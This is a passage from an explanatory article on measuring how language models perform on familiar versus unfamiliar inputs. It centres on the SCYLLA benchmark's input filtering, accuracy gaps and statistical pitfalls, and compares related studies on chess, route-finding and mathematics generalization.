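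In a second experiment, the researchers showed a model both versions of a program and told it to choose the one it was more confident about, without mentioning that one was an altered copy. For programs written by GPT-4o, all ten models chose the original more often, between 79.0% and 98.9% of the time. For the grammar programs, they chose each version about half the time. Even o3-mini, which was almost perfectly accurate on both versions, chose GPT-4o's original 97.4% of the time. This test may therefore detect familiarity when accuracy is too high to show a difference. A SCYLLA tester could offer a model two lists with equally long numbers and see which one it chooses to sort.

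GPT-4o wrote the familiar programs for all ten models, whereas Qi and colleagues collected separate examples from each model for SCYLLA. Using one set assumes that GPT-4o's programs are familiar to every model, which seems safe for standard sorting and search methods because they appear in many textbooks and tutorials. It also gives every model the same test.

The study's third source of programs was solutions to LeetCode contest problems, which the researchers divided by date. GPT-4o scored 91.2% on original solutions to problems from before its training cutoff and 77.9% on altered ones. For problems published after the cutoff, it scored 89.4% and 79.6%. The newer original solutions were thus barely harder for it than the older ones, but altering them still lowered its score by about ten points. Yang and colleagues suggest that new code contains many of the same patterns as old code, so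 a recent date does not make a program unfamiliar.

### Asking a model to write unfamiliar text

SCYLLA doesn't ask the model for unfamiliar inputs because it treats whatever a model writes as familiar to that model. But a model can write examples that are unfamiliar to a different system. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used examples written by a language model to train classifiers to recognize inputs outside their area.

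Their definition of OOD is narrower than SCYLLA's. For a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or harmless, the ID inputs are comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Mathematics problems are far-OOD because they come from a different domain. Film reviews from the SST-2 dataset are near-OOD because they come from a related domain but have different labels. Since the researchers had the ID dataset, they didn't need to estimate which inputs were familiar.

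The researchers used Llama 3 70B Instruct to write the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. For near-OOD text, they put in-distribution examples in the prompt. For far-OOD text, they first asked the model for a few sample texts, then used those as examples in a second prompt to get more variety. They removed invalid, repetitive and low-quality texts, as well as very long and very short ones. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to classify inputs as toxic, harmless or OOD.

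To compare detectors, they set each one to accept 95% of the real ID inputs and measured what percentage of real OOD inputs it wrongly accepted as well. The other methods in the comparison had trained only on ID data and judged inputs by measures such as the classifier's confidence. With Civil Comments as the ID data, the error rates were:

| Real OOD inputs | Trained on model-written OOD text | Trained on real OOD text | Best method without OOD text |
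|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.36% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 10.16% | 0.055% | 61.89% |
| Machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) | 12.66% | 4.79% | 83.83% |

Model-written examples worked perfectly for mathematics, which looks nothing like online comments, but were much less effective for text close to the in-distribution data. When both datasets contained conversations about harmful behaviour, but in different categories, the detector trained on model-written text wrongly accepted 55.78% of out-of-distribution inputs, compared with 22.00% for the detector trained on real examples.

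The detectors could sometimes recognize types of text they had not been trained on. One trained on model-written versions of hate speech and mathematics problems also rejected every real programming problem. This suggests that unfamiliar examples can be useful in training without matching the exact inputs a system later receives, at least when those inputs are very different from the familiar ones.

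## Filtering invalid and duplicate inputs

The last step in building SCYLLA's test sets is to remove invalid and duplicate inputs, which Qi and colleagues found in both sets. The 256 ID inputs they kept for each task were usually no more than 2.6% of the examples they had collected. Both sets end up with 256 inputs however many examples the filter rejects, so their final size doesn't show how much it removed.

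Qi and colleagues' paper doesn't list the checks for each task or report how many inputs failed them, and the instructions published with their code don't describe the checks either. Anyone reusing the benchmark will need to read the filtering code for each task, though the task descriptions imply most of what that code needs to check.

### What makes an input valid

Every list must be complete and follow the rules in the prompt. A model can break these rules by copying the placeholders from the prompt, writing a decimal, or reaching its output limit in the middle of a list. Other requirements depend on the task:

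| Task | What a valid input needs | Example in SCYLLA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest number | At least one number | 48, 2, 64, 29, 85, 7, 41 |
| kth largest number | A k no greater than the length of the list | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 with k = 3 |
| Most frequent number (the mode) | One number that occurs more often than any other | 9, 17, 25, 9, 25, 9, 17 |
| Two numbers that add up to a target | At least one such pair | 73, 41, 29, 12, 55, 4 with target 41 |
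| Subset that adds up to a target | At least one such subset | 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38, 44, 50, 56 with target 240 |
| Shortest round trip | A symmetric table of distances, with zeros from each city to itself | A table for five cities |

In the two-number example, 29 + 12 = 41 is the only solution. If the target were 42, the question would have no answer.

A tester who picks target sums at random will get many questions with no solution, especially with unfamiliar numbers. Eight numbers form 28 pairs. If the numbers go up to 100, the sums of those pairs cover at most 28 of the 201 possible targets, or 14%. If they go up to 9,999, the sums cover at most 0.14%. Choosing two numbers from the list and using their sum as the target is much easier, and it guarantees a solution in both sets.

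Distance tables have a similar problem. If a tester fills every cell of a four-city table independently from 9,899 values, the chance that all six pairs of matching cells agree is about 1 in 10²⁴.

Writing these rules by hand is practical for 20 simple tasks but not for thousands of different ones. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) created test inputs for programming-contest problems and had a language model write a validation function for each problem. The function checks the values' types and ranges and any logical constraints, and the pipeline discards inputs that fail. The researchers preferred this to asking a model to judge each input directly.

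They also found that inputs are more likely to be valid when a model writes a program to generate them than when it writes them directly. A SCYLLA tester can't use this method for the familiar set, because a program that drew random numbers would produce valid lists that didn't reflect the model's own tendencies.

### Finding the correct answers

The elicited examples come without answers. An ordinary program, called a solver, can work out the answers and check validity at the same time:

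```
for each input x:
    if x breaks a rule on format, size or symmetry:
        reject x
    answers = every correct answer to x
    if answers is empty:
        reject x
    otherwise:
        save x together with answers
```

SCYLLA's lists are short enough for the solver to try every possibility. A list of 16 numbers contains 120 pairs, 1,820 groups of four and 65,535 non-empty subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

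Many valid inputs have more than one correct answer, so a tester who saved only one would mark some correct replies wrong. For example, one of the OOD lists that Qi and colleagues printed for the longest increasing subsequence task is 7015, 2930, 9379, 2135, 4033, 7591. Both 2930, 4033, 7591 and 2135, 4033, 7591 are correct. A symmetric distance table always has at least two shortest round trips, since travelling the same route backwards covers the same distance.

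*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a benchmark of 44 tasks, ranging from simple arithmetic to Sudoku. Its program skips problems with no solution. For the rest, it either verifies that there is exactly one solution or lists all the solutions and accepts any of them as an answer.

Contest problems are harder to solve by brute force, so He and colleagues used up to eight correct human-written programs per problem. They ran these on all the inputs and trusted the outputs if two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. A SCYLLA tester could do something similar by writing two solvers that use different methods and investigating every disagreement. For about a quarter of the contest problems, He and colleagues also needed a special function to compare outputs, for example because the order of the items in an answer didn't matter.

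### How validity checks change the distribution

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x before filtering, and let v(x) be 1 if x is valid and 0 if it isn't. The distribution after filtering is:

p′(x) = p(x) × v(x) / Σ p(y) × v(y)

The sum in the denominator is the share of inputs that pass. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1 and keeps p′(x) ∝ p(x) × v(x). If one valid list was twice as common as another before filtering, it still is afterwards. But the filter can greatly change the mix of lists, because some kinds pass more often than others.

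Suppose a tester wants lists for the task of removing duplicate numbers and keeps only those with at least one repeat. Before filtering, half of the lists have four numbers and half have twelve, all drawn independently from 0 to 100. About 5.8% of the short lists contain a repeat, compared with 49.3% of the long ones. After filtering, the long lists make up 89% of the set, and the average length rises from 8 to about 11. If the tester copied the lengths of the OOD lists from the unfiltered pool, the ID lists would be longer on average than the OOD lists. Taking the lengths from the filtered ID set avoids this.

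A tester should record the numbers in every list the model wrote before rejecting any lists for reasons specific to the task. A list with no repeated number is useless for finding the mode, but it still shows that the model writes those numbers. If the tester discarded it before recording them, some familiar numbers would end up in the complement set.

### Removing duplicate lists

Testing a model on the same list 50 times provides little more information than testing it once. Removing the copies, however, also removes the frequencies that made the pool informative. Suppose a model has written ten lists:

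| List | Times written | Share before removing duplicates | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 6 | 60% | 33% |
| [12, 45, 7, 89] | 3 | 30% | 33% |
| [23, 56, 12, 78] | 1 | 10% | 33% |

The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.27. The ranking of the elements by frequency also changes. Before the removal, 1 makes up 15% of the elements and 12 makes up 10%, but afterwards 1 makes up 8% and 12 makes up 17%.

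Removing duplicates does not change the complement set, which depends only on whether a number occurs. It does change the familiar test set, because a list that the model wrote once now counts as much as one it wrote many times. If the model is more accurate on the lists it writes most often, its ID accuracy will be lower than it would have been with the original frequencies, and the accuracy gap will shrink.

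The tester can avoid the loss by saving a count with each distinct list. If the model answers the first two lists correctly and gets the third wrong, its accuracy is 67% when each list counts once and 90% when each counts as often as the model wrote it. The weighted figure is closer to the idea of familiar data, but instruction tuning can make a model repeat one list far more often than its frequency in the training data would suggest, and the weighted figure would then mostly measure performance on that list. It would be reasonable to publish both figures.

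The Good–Turing estimate of missing values also needs the original counts. In this example, three of the 40 elements are values that occur once, so the estimate is 7.5%. After the removal, 10 of the 12 remaining elements would be values that occur once, and the estimate would be 83%.

Exact duplicates occur almost entirely in the familiar set. With 9,899 possible values, there are about 10¹⁶ lists of four, so 10,000 random OOD lists will almost never include two that are identical. A duplicate filter might reject a third of the model's own lists and none of the OOD lists.

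### Near-duplicates

The lists [5, 10, 15, 20] and [5, 10, 15, 25] are different, but a model that can sort one can probably sort the other. SaliTrap, a July 2026 benchmark, has stricter filters for such near-duplicates. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether models notice that an everyday request can't work as stated. In the title question, a user who wants a car washed asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, which leaves the car at home.

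Experts wrote a few scenarios of this kind, and a language model generated more. A new scenario had to pass four filters, each of which compared it with those already accepted:

- The name of the scenario must be new.
- The text of the question must not be too similar to an earlier one.
- The statement of why the request is impossible must not be too similar either.
- The combination of tool, object and action must be new.

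Both similarity filters use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The researchers calculated it on characters, after replacing all numerals with a placeholder. This suits their questions, because changing 50 metres to 60 doesn't create a new scenario. The same replacement would make the filters useless for SCYLLA, because every number list would look the same.

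A SCYLLA tester could compare the numbers instead. The two lists above share three numbers out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. But a limit on similarity would again mostly affect the familiar set, where lists drawn from about a hundred values often overlap. It would also remove habits such as counting up in fives, which help make the model's own lists familiar. For most SCYLLA tasks, removing only exact duplicates is probably better.

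SaliTrap's filters for validity are less mechanical. One language model checks that the request is still impossible, another checks that a solver can't avoid the problem by answering some harmless part of the question, and a third rates how natural the wording is. Then a strong model attempts the question. If it identifies the problem too easily, the pipeline rewrites the question to hide the problem better. The final selection favours questions the model failed.

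Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 models, and the best avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the questions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how they chose the questions. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common such failures are in everyday use.

Choosing questions based on whether the model fails them would bias a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model is right on 90% of both sets, and the tester keeps every OOD question it got wrong but only half of those it got right. Its OOD accuracy falls to 82%, and the resulting 8-point gap has nothing to do with familiarity. A tester can also raise the accuracy by accident, by looking for faulty questions only among those the model got wrong. Finishing all the filtering before running the model on the questions prevents both errors.

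### Tasks that need repeated numbers

The most serious difference between the two sets arises when a task requires a number to occur more than once. For lists of eight numbers drawn independently and uniformly, the figures are:

| | 101 familiar values | 9,899 unfamiliar values |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with at least one repeat | 25% | 0.3% |
| Lists with a single most frequent number | 23% | 0.3% |
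| Draws needed for 256 lists with a single most frequent number | About 1,100 | About 91,000 |

The real difference is probably larger, because a model that writes test inputs for removing duplicates is likely to include some on purpose.

If the tester makes one random OOD counterpart for each of 10,000 eight-number lists, only about 28 of the counterparts will contain a repeat, far short of the 256 needed. The tester could draw more lists until there are enough, but nearly all the lists with a repeat would contain exactly one pair of equal numbers. In SCYLLA's own example for the mode, the answer occurs three times in a list of seven and two other numbers occur twice each, so the two sets would still pose different problems.

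Leaving the lists without repeats in the test is worse. For removing duplicates, the correct answer for these lists is a copy of the input, which is easier than the real task. For finding the mode, all eight numbers are tied, so the result depends on how ties are scored. If any tied number counts as correct, as in BeyondBench, a model that picks one of them is always right. If only one particular number counts, a model that picks one at random is right 12.5% of the time. With an ID accuracy of 90%, the accuracy gap would be zero under the first rule and 77.5 points under the second.

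Qi and colleagues don't say whether they put repeats into the OOD lists on purpose. But o1-mini had perfect OOD accuracy on the simplest tasks, which include finding the mode, so probably either the lists had a clear mode or the scorer accepted ties. If the scorer accepted ties, the mode task would be almost no test of how the model handles unfamiliar numbers.

He and colleagues faced a related problem with contest questions that have only a few possible outputs, such as "Yes" and "No". Random inputs may nearly always produce the same output, so the team had a language model write a separate input generator for each possible output. A SCYLLA tester could similarly decide in advance how many lists should have a number that occurs twice, three times and so on, then build both sets to those proportions.

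An even simpler method is to filter the familiar lists first, then make each OOD list by replacing the numbers in a list that passed while keeping its pattern of repeats. For example, [9, 17, 25, 9, 25, 9, 17] might become [7341, 2086, 958, 7341, 958, 7341, 2086]. Each OOD list is valid whenever its original is, so checking for a single mode can't affect the two sets differently.

Limits on output length can also affect some inputs more than others. Srivastava and colleagues estimate how many tokens a problem needs, including room for reasoning, and shrink the problem by a fifth if the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit. Their estimate for arithmetic rises with the size of the numbers. SCYLLA's short lists should rarely reach such a limit, but in a test with long lists, those with unfamiliar numbers could end up shorter.

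### Reporting how many inputs the filter removed

A tester should publish the rejection rate for each task and each set, with separate figures for badly formatted inputs, inputs that fail a task's own requirements, and duplicates. These rates show how much the filter could have changed the result. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the unfiltered inputs correctly, and the filter removes 5% of them. Its accuracy on the rest could range from 78.9%, if it would have got all the removed inputs right, to 84.2%, if it would have got them all wrong. If the filter removes 75%, the range is 20% to 100%.

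This calculation works only for inputs that have a correct answer, such as duplicates or lists that are too easy. For other inputs, it helps to compare the filtered sets by reporting each set's average length, number of repeats and number of correct answers per question. These can differ even when the rejection rates are similar, since a filter can reject 10% of each set but remove mainly long lists from one and short lists from the other.

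## What the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs shows

The tester runs the model on both test sets and subtracts its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from its accuracy on familiar ones. Qi and colleagues did this for 28 models from 2024 or earlier and found that the gap grew and then shrank as tasks got harder. Larger models tended to have their largest gap on harder tasks. They interpret the gap as a sign of how much a model relies on memorization. However, a fixed disadvantage on unfamiliar inputs, whatever its cause, would produce much the same pattern.

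### Five levels of difficulty

Qi and colleagues sorted 17 of SCYLLA's 20 tasks by time complexity, which is how fast the number of steps in an algorithm grows as the input gets longer. For example, finding the smallest of N numbers takes about N steps, because a program only has to check each number once.

| Level | Growth in steps | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | Smallest number, largest number, most frequent number |
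| 2 | N to N² | kth largest number, sorting, removing duplicates, two numbers with a given sum |
| 3 | N² to N³ | Three numbers with a given sum, a sum in a given range, or a sum divisible by ten |
| 4 | N³ to N⁴ | The same three tasks with four numbers |
| 5 | 2ᴺ | The same three tasks with a subset of any size, and the shortest round trip |

Most levels cover a range because some algorithms are faster than others. To find two numbers with a given sum, a program can try every pair, which takes about N² steps, or store the numbers in a lookup table, which takes about N.

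The other three tasks, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence, have solutions with very different running times, so the researchers left them out of the main results. They used these tasks to guess which algorithms two models were using, by checking which level's OOD accuracy was closest to the model's accuracy on each task. They concluded that Mistral 7B used a less efficient algorithm than Llama 3 8B on two of the tasks. This inference is weak because a model can also score lower by making more mistakes with the same algorithm.

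Time complexity is a good guide to difficulty for long lists, but SCYLLA's lists are short, usually 4 to 16 numbers. A list of eight numbers contains 56 groups of three and 70 groups of four, so level 4 has only 25% more groups to check than level 3. Some level 5 questions are easy. For the question about a subset with a sum divisible by ten, SCYLLA's example list is 2, 8, 18, 28, 38, 48, and the first two numbers already solve it. About 94% of random eight-number lists contain a pair with a sum divisible by ten.

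The researchers gave the models no solved examples. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", and the models had to finish their responses with an answer in a fixed format.

### From two accuracies to one score

With A_ID for accuracy on familiar inputs and A_OOD for accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the two measures are:

gap = max(0, A_ID − A_OOD)

S = A_OOD − max(0, A_ID − A_OOD)

The generalization score, S, ranges from −1 to 1 and equals the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs minus the accuracy gap. If a model gets 60% of the familiar inputs and 25% of the unfamiliar ones right, the gap is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 and the score is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10. A negative score means the model was more than twice as accurate on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones.

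The score penalizes a model for doing better on familiar inputs. A model with 25% accuracy on both sets would score 0.25, well above a model with 60% on familiar inputs and 25% on unfamiliar ones, although it is no better on either set. This penalty makes sense for measuring reliance on memorization but not for choosing a model to use. Very different models can also get the same score. For example, a model would score 0 with 0% on both sets, or with 100% on familiar inputs and 50% on unfamiliar ones.

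### Results for models from 2024

Qi and colleagues call the level where the gap is largest a model's critical complexity. These are the scores for six of the 28 models:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.801 | 0.392 | 0.214 | −0.005 | 0.044 | Level 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.900 | 0.882 | −0.109 | −0.218 | −0.050 | Level 4 |
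| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.847 | 0.516 | 0.262 | Level 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.457 | 0.238 | Level 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.517 | −0.008 | Level 5 |
| o1-mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.680 | Level 5 |

The results table gives the scores but not the accuracies used to compute them. Each score still limits how large the gap can be. For Llama-3-70B at level 4, the gap must be between 21.8 points (if OOD accuracy was 0) and 60.9 points (if ID accuracy was 100%). For o1-mini at the same level, the gap is at most 2.6 points, which is much smaller than Llama-3-70B's.

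Qi and colleagues call the rise and fall of the gap the generalization valley. On easy tasks, models do well on both sets. As tasks get harder, OOD accuracy drops first and the gap widens. Beyond the peak, ID accuracy drops too and the gap narrows. This probably explains why Llama-3-8B scores higher at level 4 than the much larger Llama-3-70B. The smaller model was already past its peak and may have got very little right on either set.

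The peak moved from level 2 in Llama-3-8B to level 4 in the two larger Llama models. The researchers concluded that larger models can handle harder tasks before they rely too much on memorization, but that they still eventually do so.

GPT-4o-mini is an exception, because its gap peaked at a higher level than the larger GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained it more aggressively on high-quality data based on GPT-4o, which improved its generalization on hard tasks. The scores give little support to this explanation. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o at level 4 but far lower at level 5, and that large drop may be why its gap peaked there. The gap for o1-mini also peaked at level 5, but o1-mini scored 0.680 at that level, compared with −0.008 for GPT-4o-mini, so a later peak is not always a good sign. Since level 5 is the last one, the gap might also have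 kept growing on harder tasks.

Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.617 on the easiest tasks, which is oddly low given that the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.934 and the versions of the 7B model tuned for mathematics and programming scored about 0.97. It seems unlikely that Qwen2.5-7B was so much worse than these models at finding the smallest number in a list. It may have had trouble with the answer format, or its own test set may have been unusual.

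### A fixed disadvantage gives the same pattern

The gap must be small when both accuracies are near 0 or near 100%, so it can rise and fall even if nothing about the model's reliance on memorization changes. To see this, imagine that unfamiliar inputs always divide a model's odds of a correct answer by 4.5. An ID accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 4.5 gives 1 to 3, which is an accuracy of 25%. Applying the same rule at five levels to a weaker model, and to a stronger one with eight times the odds at every level, gives these invented results:

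| Level | Weaker model, ID | Weaker model, OOD | Gap | Stronger model, ID | Stronger model, OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 66.7% | 23.3 | 98.6% | 94.1% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 35.0 | 92.3% | 72.7% | 19.6 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 5.3% | 14.7 | 66.7% | 30.8% | 35.9 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 19.8% | 5.2% | 14.6 |

The gap rises and then falls in both models, peaking at level 3 in the weaker model and level 4 in the stronger one. These are SCYLLA's two main findings, yet the disadvantage on unfamiliar numbers is the same everywhere. That disadvantage could come from memorization or from the greater length of the unfamiliar numbers.

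A tester can check for this by dividing the odds of a correct answer on familiar inputs by the odds on unfamiliar ones at each level. If this ratio stays about the same, the valley comes only from subtracting percentages. If the ratio also peaks in the middle, unfamiliar inputs do cause more trouble at that level. The ratio is unreliable when accuracy is very low or very high, because it then depends on only a few answers.

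### Small samples and separate test sets

With 256 inputs in each set, the standard error of the gap on one task is:

√(A_ID × (1 − A_ID) / 256 + A_OOD × (1 − A_OOD) / 256)

The standard error of the gap is largest, at 4.4 points, when both accuracies are 50%. In that case, a measured gap of 10 points could easily reflect a true gap of 2 or 18. Averaging over three tasks reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points.

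The score is less precise than the gap because it counts OOD accuracy twice. Its standard error can reach 7 points on one task and 4 points on an average of three tasks. At level 4, Llama-3.1-405B scored 5.9 points higher than GPT-4o, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 5.7, so the two models may have been equally good.

Setting negative gaps to zero also makes the average gap slightly too large. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on both sets would still have an average gap of about 1.8 points on a single task, because chance differences would count in only one direction. When all the gaps are small, the location of the peak may also be due to chance. The researchers describe o1-mini's gap curve as almost flat, so we can learn very little from its critical complexity.

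Each model had its own test, and some tests may have been easier than others. This matters for ranking models, but not for comparing one model's two accuracies. To rank models, a tester could also run them all on a common set, with familiar lists made from numbers that every model wrote and unfamiliar lists made from numbers that none of them wrote.

### The case for memorization

Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that their design rules out several other explanations for the accuracy gap. The tasks need almost no background knowledge, so a model shouldn't fail because it is missing a fact. Each evaluation uses new test inputs, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact questions. Both sets have lists of the same lengths. In their view, the main remaining difference is whether the model is familiar with the numbers.

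That last step is the weak one, because the unfamiliar numbers are also longer. But other research suggests that familiarity matters even without a difference in length. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) estimated how familiar tokens were to Pythia, a family of open models, from their index numbers in the tokenizer, which are usually lower for common tokens. It tested how well the models could pick up patterns from a prompt when the tokens came from different index ranges. The models learned to do this earlier and faster with familiar tokens. The gap shrank during training, then levelled off after about 20,000 steps without disappearing. Because the study compared tokens rather than numbers, it avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs being longer.

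Even if familiarity causes the gap, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs may not measure generalization alone. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored models' written reasoning for signs of memorization. The average score was higher on rare inputs than on ordinary ones, both for applied mathematics (0.482 versus 0.43) and for a capitalization task (0.415 versus 0.346). If these scores are accurate, models may rely more on memorized patterns when an input is unfamiliar, though the patterns seem to help less there. On ordinary inputs, correct answers had higher memorization scores than wrong ones (0.392 versus 0.356), but on rare inputs wrong answers had higher scores than correct ones (0.468 versus 0.443).

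### Newer models and unfamiliar chess positions

The front page of Qi and colleagues' code repository lists no results for newer models. Testing them might not reveal much, because o1-mini already scored at least 0.949 on the first four levels. A model with nearly perfect accuracy on both sets has almost no gap, whether it generalizes well or has had enough practice with large numbers too.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models on a harder task, chess. It uses 500 positions of each of three kinds. The first kind, familiar positions, had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The second kind came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not occur in the database. The third kind had both kings and up to ten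 other pieces per side placed on random squares.

They asked each model for the best move and used a chess engine to calculate how much worse the position became, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. With the models' reasoning at its lowest setting or switched off, the average losses and shares of illegal moves were:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, loss | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal | Claude Opus 4.6, loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal |
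|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Random pieces | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

The size of the losses has the same problem as SCYLLA's gap, because the unfamiliar positions may be harder. Even a specialized chess engine's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three kinds of position. Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider the illegal moves better evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a randomly placed king is more likely to be under attack, which makes many normal moves illegal. The researchers also counted answers in invalid notation as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers overall.

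The study's results also support different conclusions depending on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. When GPT-5 used moderate instead of minimal reasoning, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 on common positions and from about 846 to 299 on random pieces. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287, but the ratio grew from about 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues emphasize the ratio and conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies memorization. If the gap were measured as a difference, as in SCYLLA, the same results would suggest that reasoning made the model rely much less on memorization.

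### Longer solutions and unfamiliar elements

Neither study can fully separate familiarity from difficulty, because the researchers didn't know what the models had trained on. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* by training small models from scratch to find the shortest route between two points on a map. They first trained the models on random walks through all the maps, to teach them which points were next to each other, and then on shortest routes from only one map. The models had to write the whole route without working through it first.

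The models found more than 90% of the shortest routes on new maps when the routes were no longer than those in training. So they could apply a rule to points they had never practised it on, much as a model might sort numbers it has seen in text but never in a list. Zhao, Tan and colleagues' letter models had failed at something similar. The difference may be that these models had already become familiar with the points through random walks before they learned the task.

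On longer routes, the models did much worse. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two parts short enough to be within the training range and tested the parts separately:

| Result | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

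The models' ability to solve the separate parts hardly changed, so most of the decline came from putting the parts together. Sampling ten routes and choosing the shortest improved the results but didn't stop the decline. Adding training examples with routes of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, helped more and raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%.

A SCYLLA tester could similarly use the addition check suggested earlier to limit the comparison between the two sets to questions for which the model got all the necessary additions right. If the gap disappears, arithmetic with longer numbers probably caused it.

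In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) use the term Complexity Out-of-Distribution for problems whose simplest solutions are more complex than any in the training data. They measure complexity by the solution, for example by the number of reasoning steps it needs, and not by the length of the input. A short logic puzzle can require more steps than a long string of repeated letters. They argue that more training data can't fully solve this, because someone can always write a question that needs a longer solution.

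SCYLLA's gap can miss this kind of failure. A model that has learned only short solutions may fail on both sets when the tasks need longer ones. If it gets 3% of each set right at level 5, its gap is zero, which would normally suggest that it doesn't rely on memorization. The tester should therefore report both accuracies with the gap.

### Measuring the gap before and after training

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark that uses 40 problem generators to create mathematics questions at several levels of complexity. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on 100 questions at each level. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the simplest questions and fell towards zero on the most complex. Better models have appeared since, so the design of the second experiment now matters more than the exact levels at which these four failed.

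In that experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, and tested it on those levels and harder ones before and after training. The researchers define the harder questions as OOD, so a gap is expected. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't change between the two tests, so any change in the gap must come from the training.

The gap grew by different amounts in different subjects. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels and to 83% at the harder ones, so most of the improvement carried over. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels and only 8 points at the harder ones, which widened the gap by 23 points.

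Another test used questions that look like the ones in training but need a different approach. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the unusual ones from 70% to about 40%. The model could solve most of the unusual questions before it was trained on the standard method, so the drop is much stronger evidence of reliance on familiar patterns than a single measurement of the accuracy gap.

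The same approach would work for SCYLLA with an open model. A tester could divide the complement set into two random halves, train the model to sort lists of numbers from one half, and test it on new lists from both. The numbers in the two halves would be equally long, so if accuracy improved mainly on the half used in training, the reason would have to be familiarity with particular numbers. If accuracy improved equally on both, the model would have become better at handling long numbers in general, and much of the original gap may have had little to do with which numbers it had seen.

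## Checking the approximation against real training data

The most direct check is to run the procedure on a model with public training data and see whether the numbers it writes are the ones that appear most often in that data. No published study appears to do this for test inputs. Researchers have compared other kinds of model output with real training data, and how closely the two match depends heavily on the task.

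### The direct test

A tester could use OLMo and its public training corpus, Dolma. The test would have three steps:

1. Elicit examples with SCYLLA's prompt and record how often each number occurs.
2. Count how often each whole number from 0 to 9,999 occurs in the corpus, ideally only in lists like those in the task.
3. Compare the two sets of frequencies.

SCYLLA only needs the elicited numbers to be generally more common than those in the complement set, so the tester doesn't have to measure how far apart the frequencies are, as total variation distance would. Instead, the tester can pair every elicited number with every number in the complement set and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the elicited number is more common in the corpus. Suppose the model wrote 12 and 45, which appear 900 and 300 times in the corpus's lists, but not 2000 or 7341, which appear 500 and 2 times. The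 elicited number is more common in three of the four pairs, so the score is 75%. A score of 50% would mean that the examples were no better than chance.

The tester should also score a rule that needs no prompting, such as treating every number up to 100 as familiar. If the rule scores as well as the model's examples, the examples have added nothing.

With an open model, the tester doesn't need samples for the first step, because the software that runs the model can report the probability of every possible next token. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) used these probabilities to measure a model's entire distribution over whole numbers. This method removes the effect of chance but not that of instruction tuning. In all 15 usable pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's choices were less evenly spread. For lists, the method works best for the first number, since each later number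 depends on those before it.

OLMo models have the same sampling problems as other language models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) drew 1,024 independent samples from each of two OLMo-3 reasoning models and found that both wrote certain values too often. A poor match between the prompted examples and the training data could therefore come from instruction tuning, so the test should also include a base model.

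### Comparisons of other kinds of output

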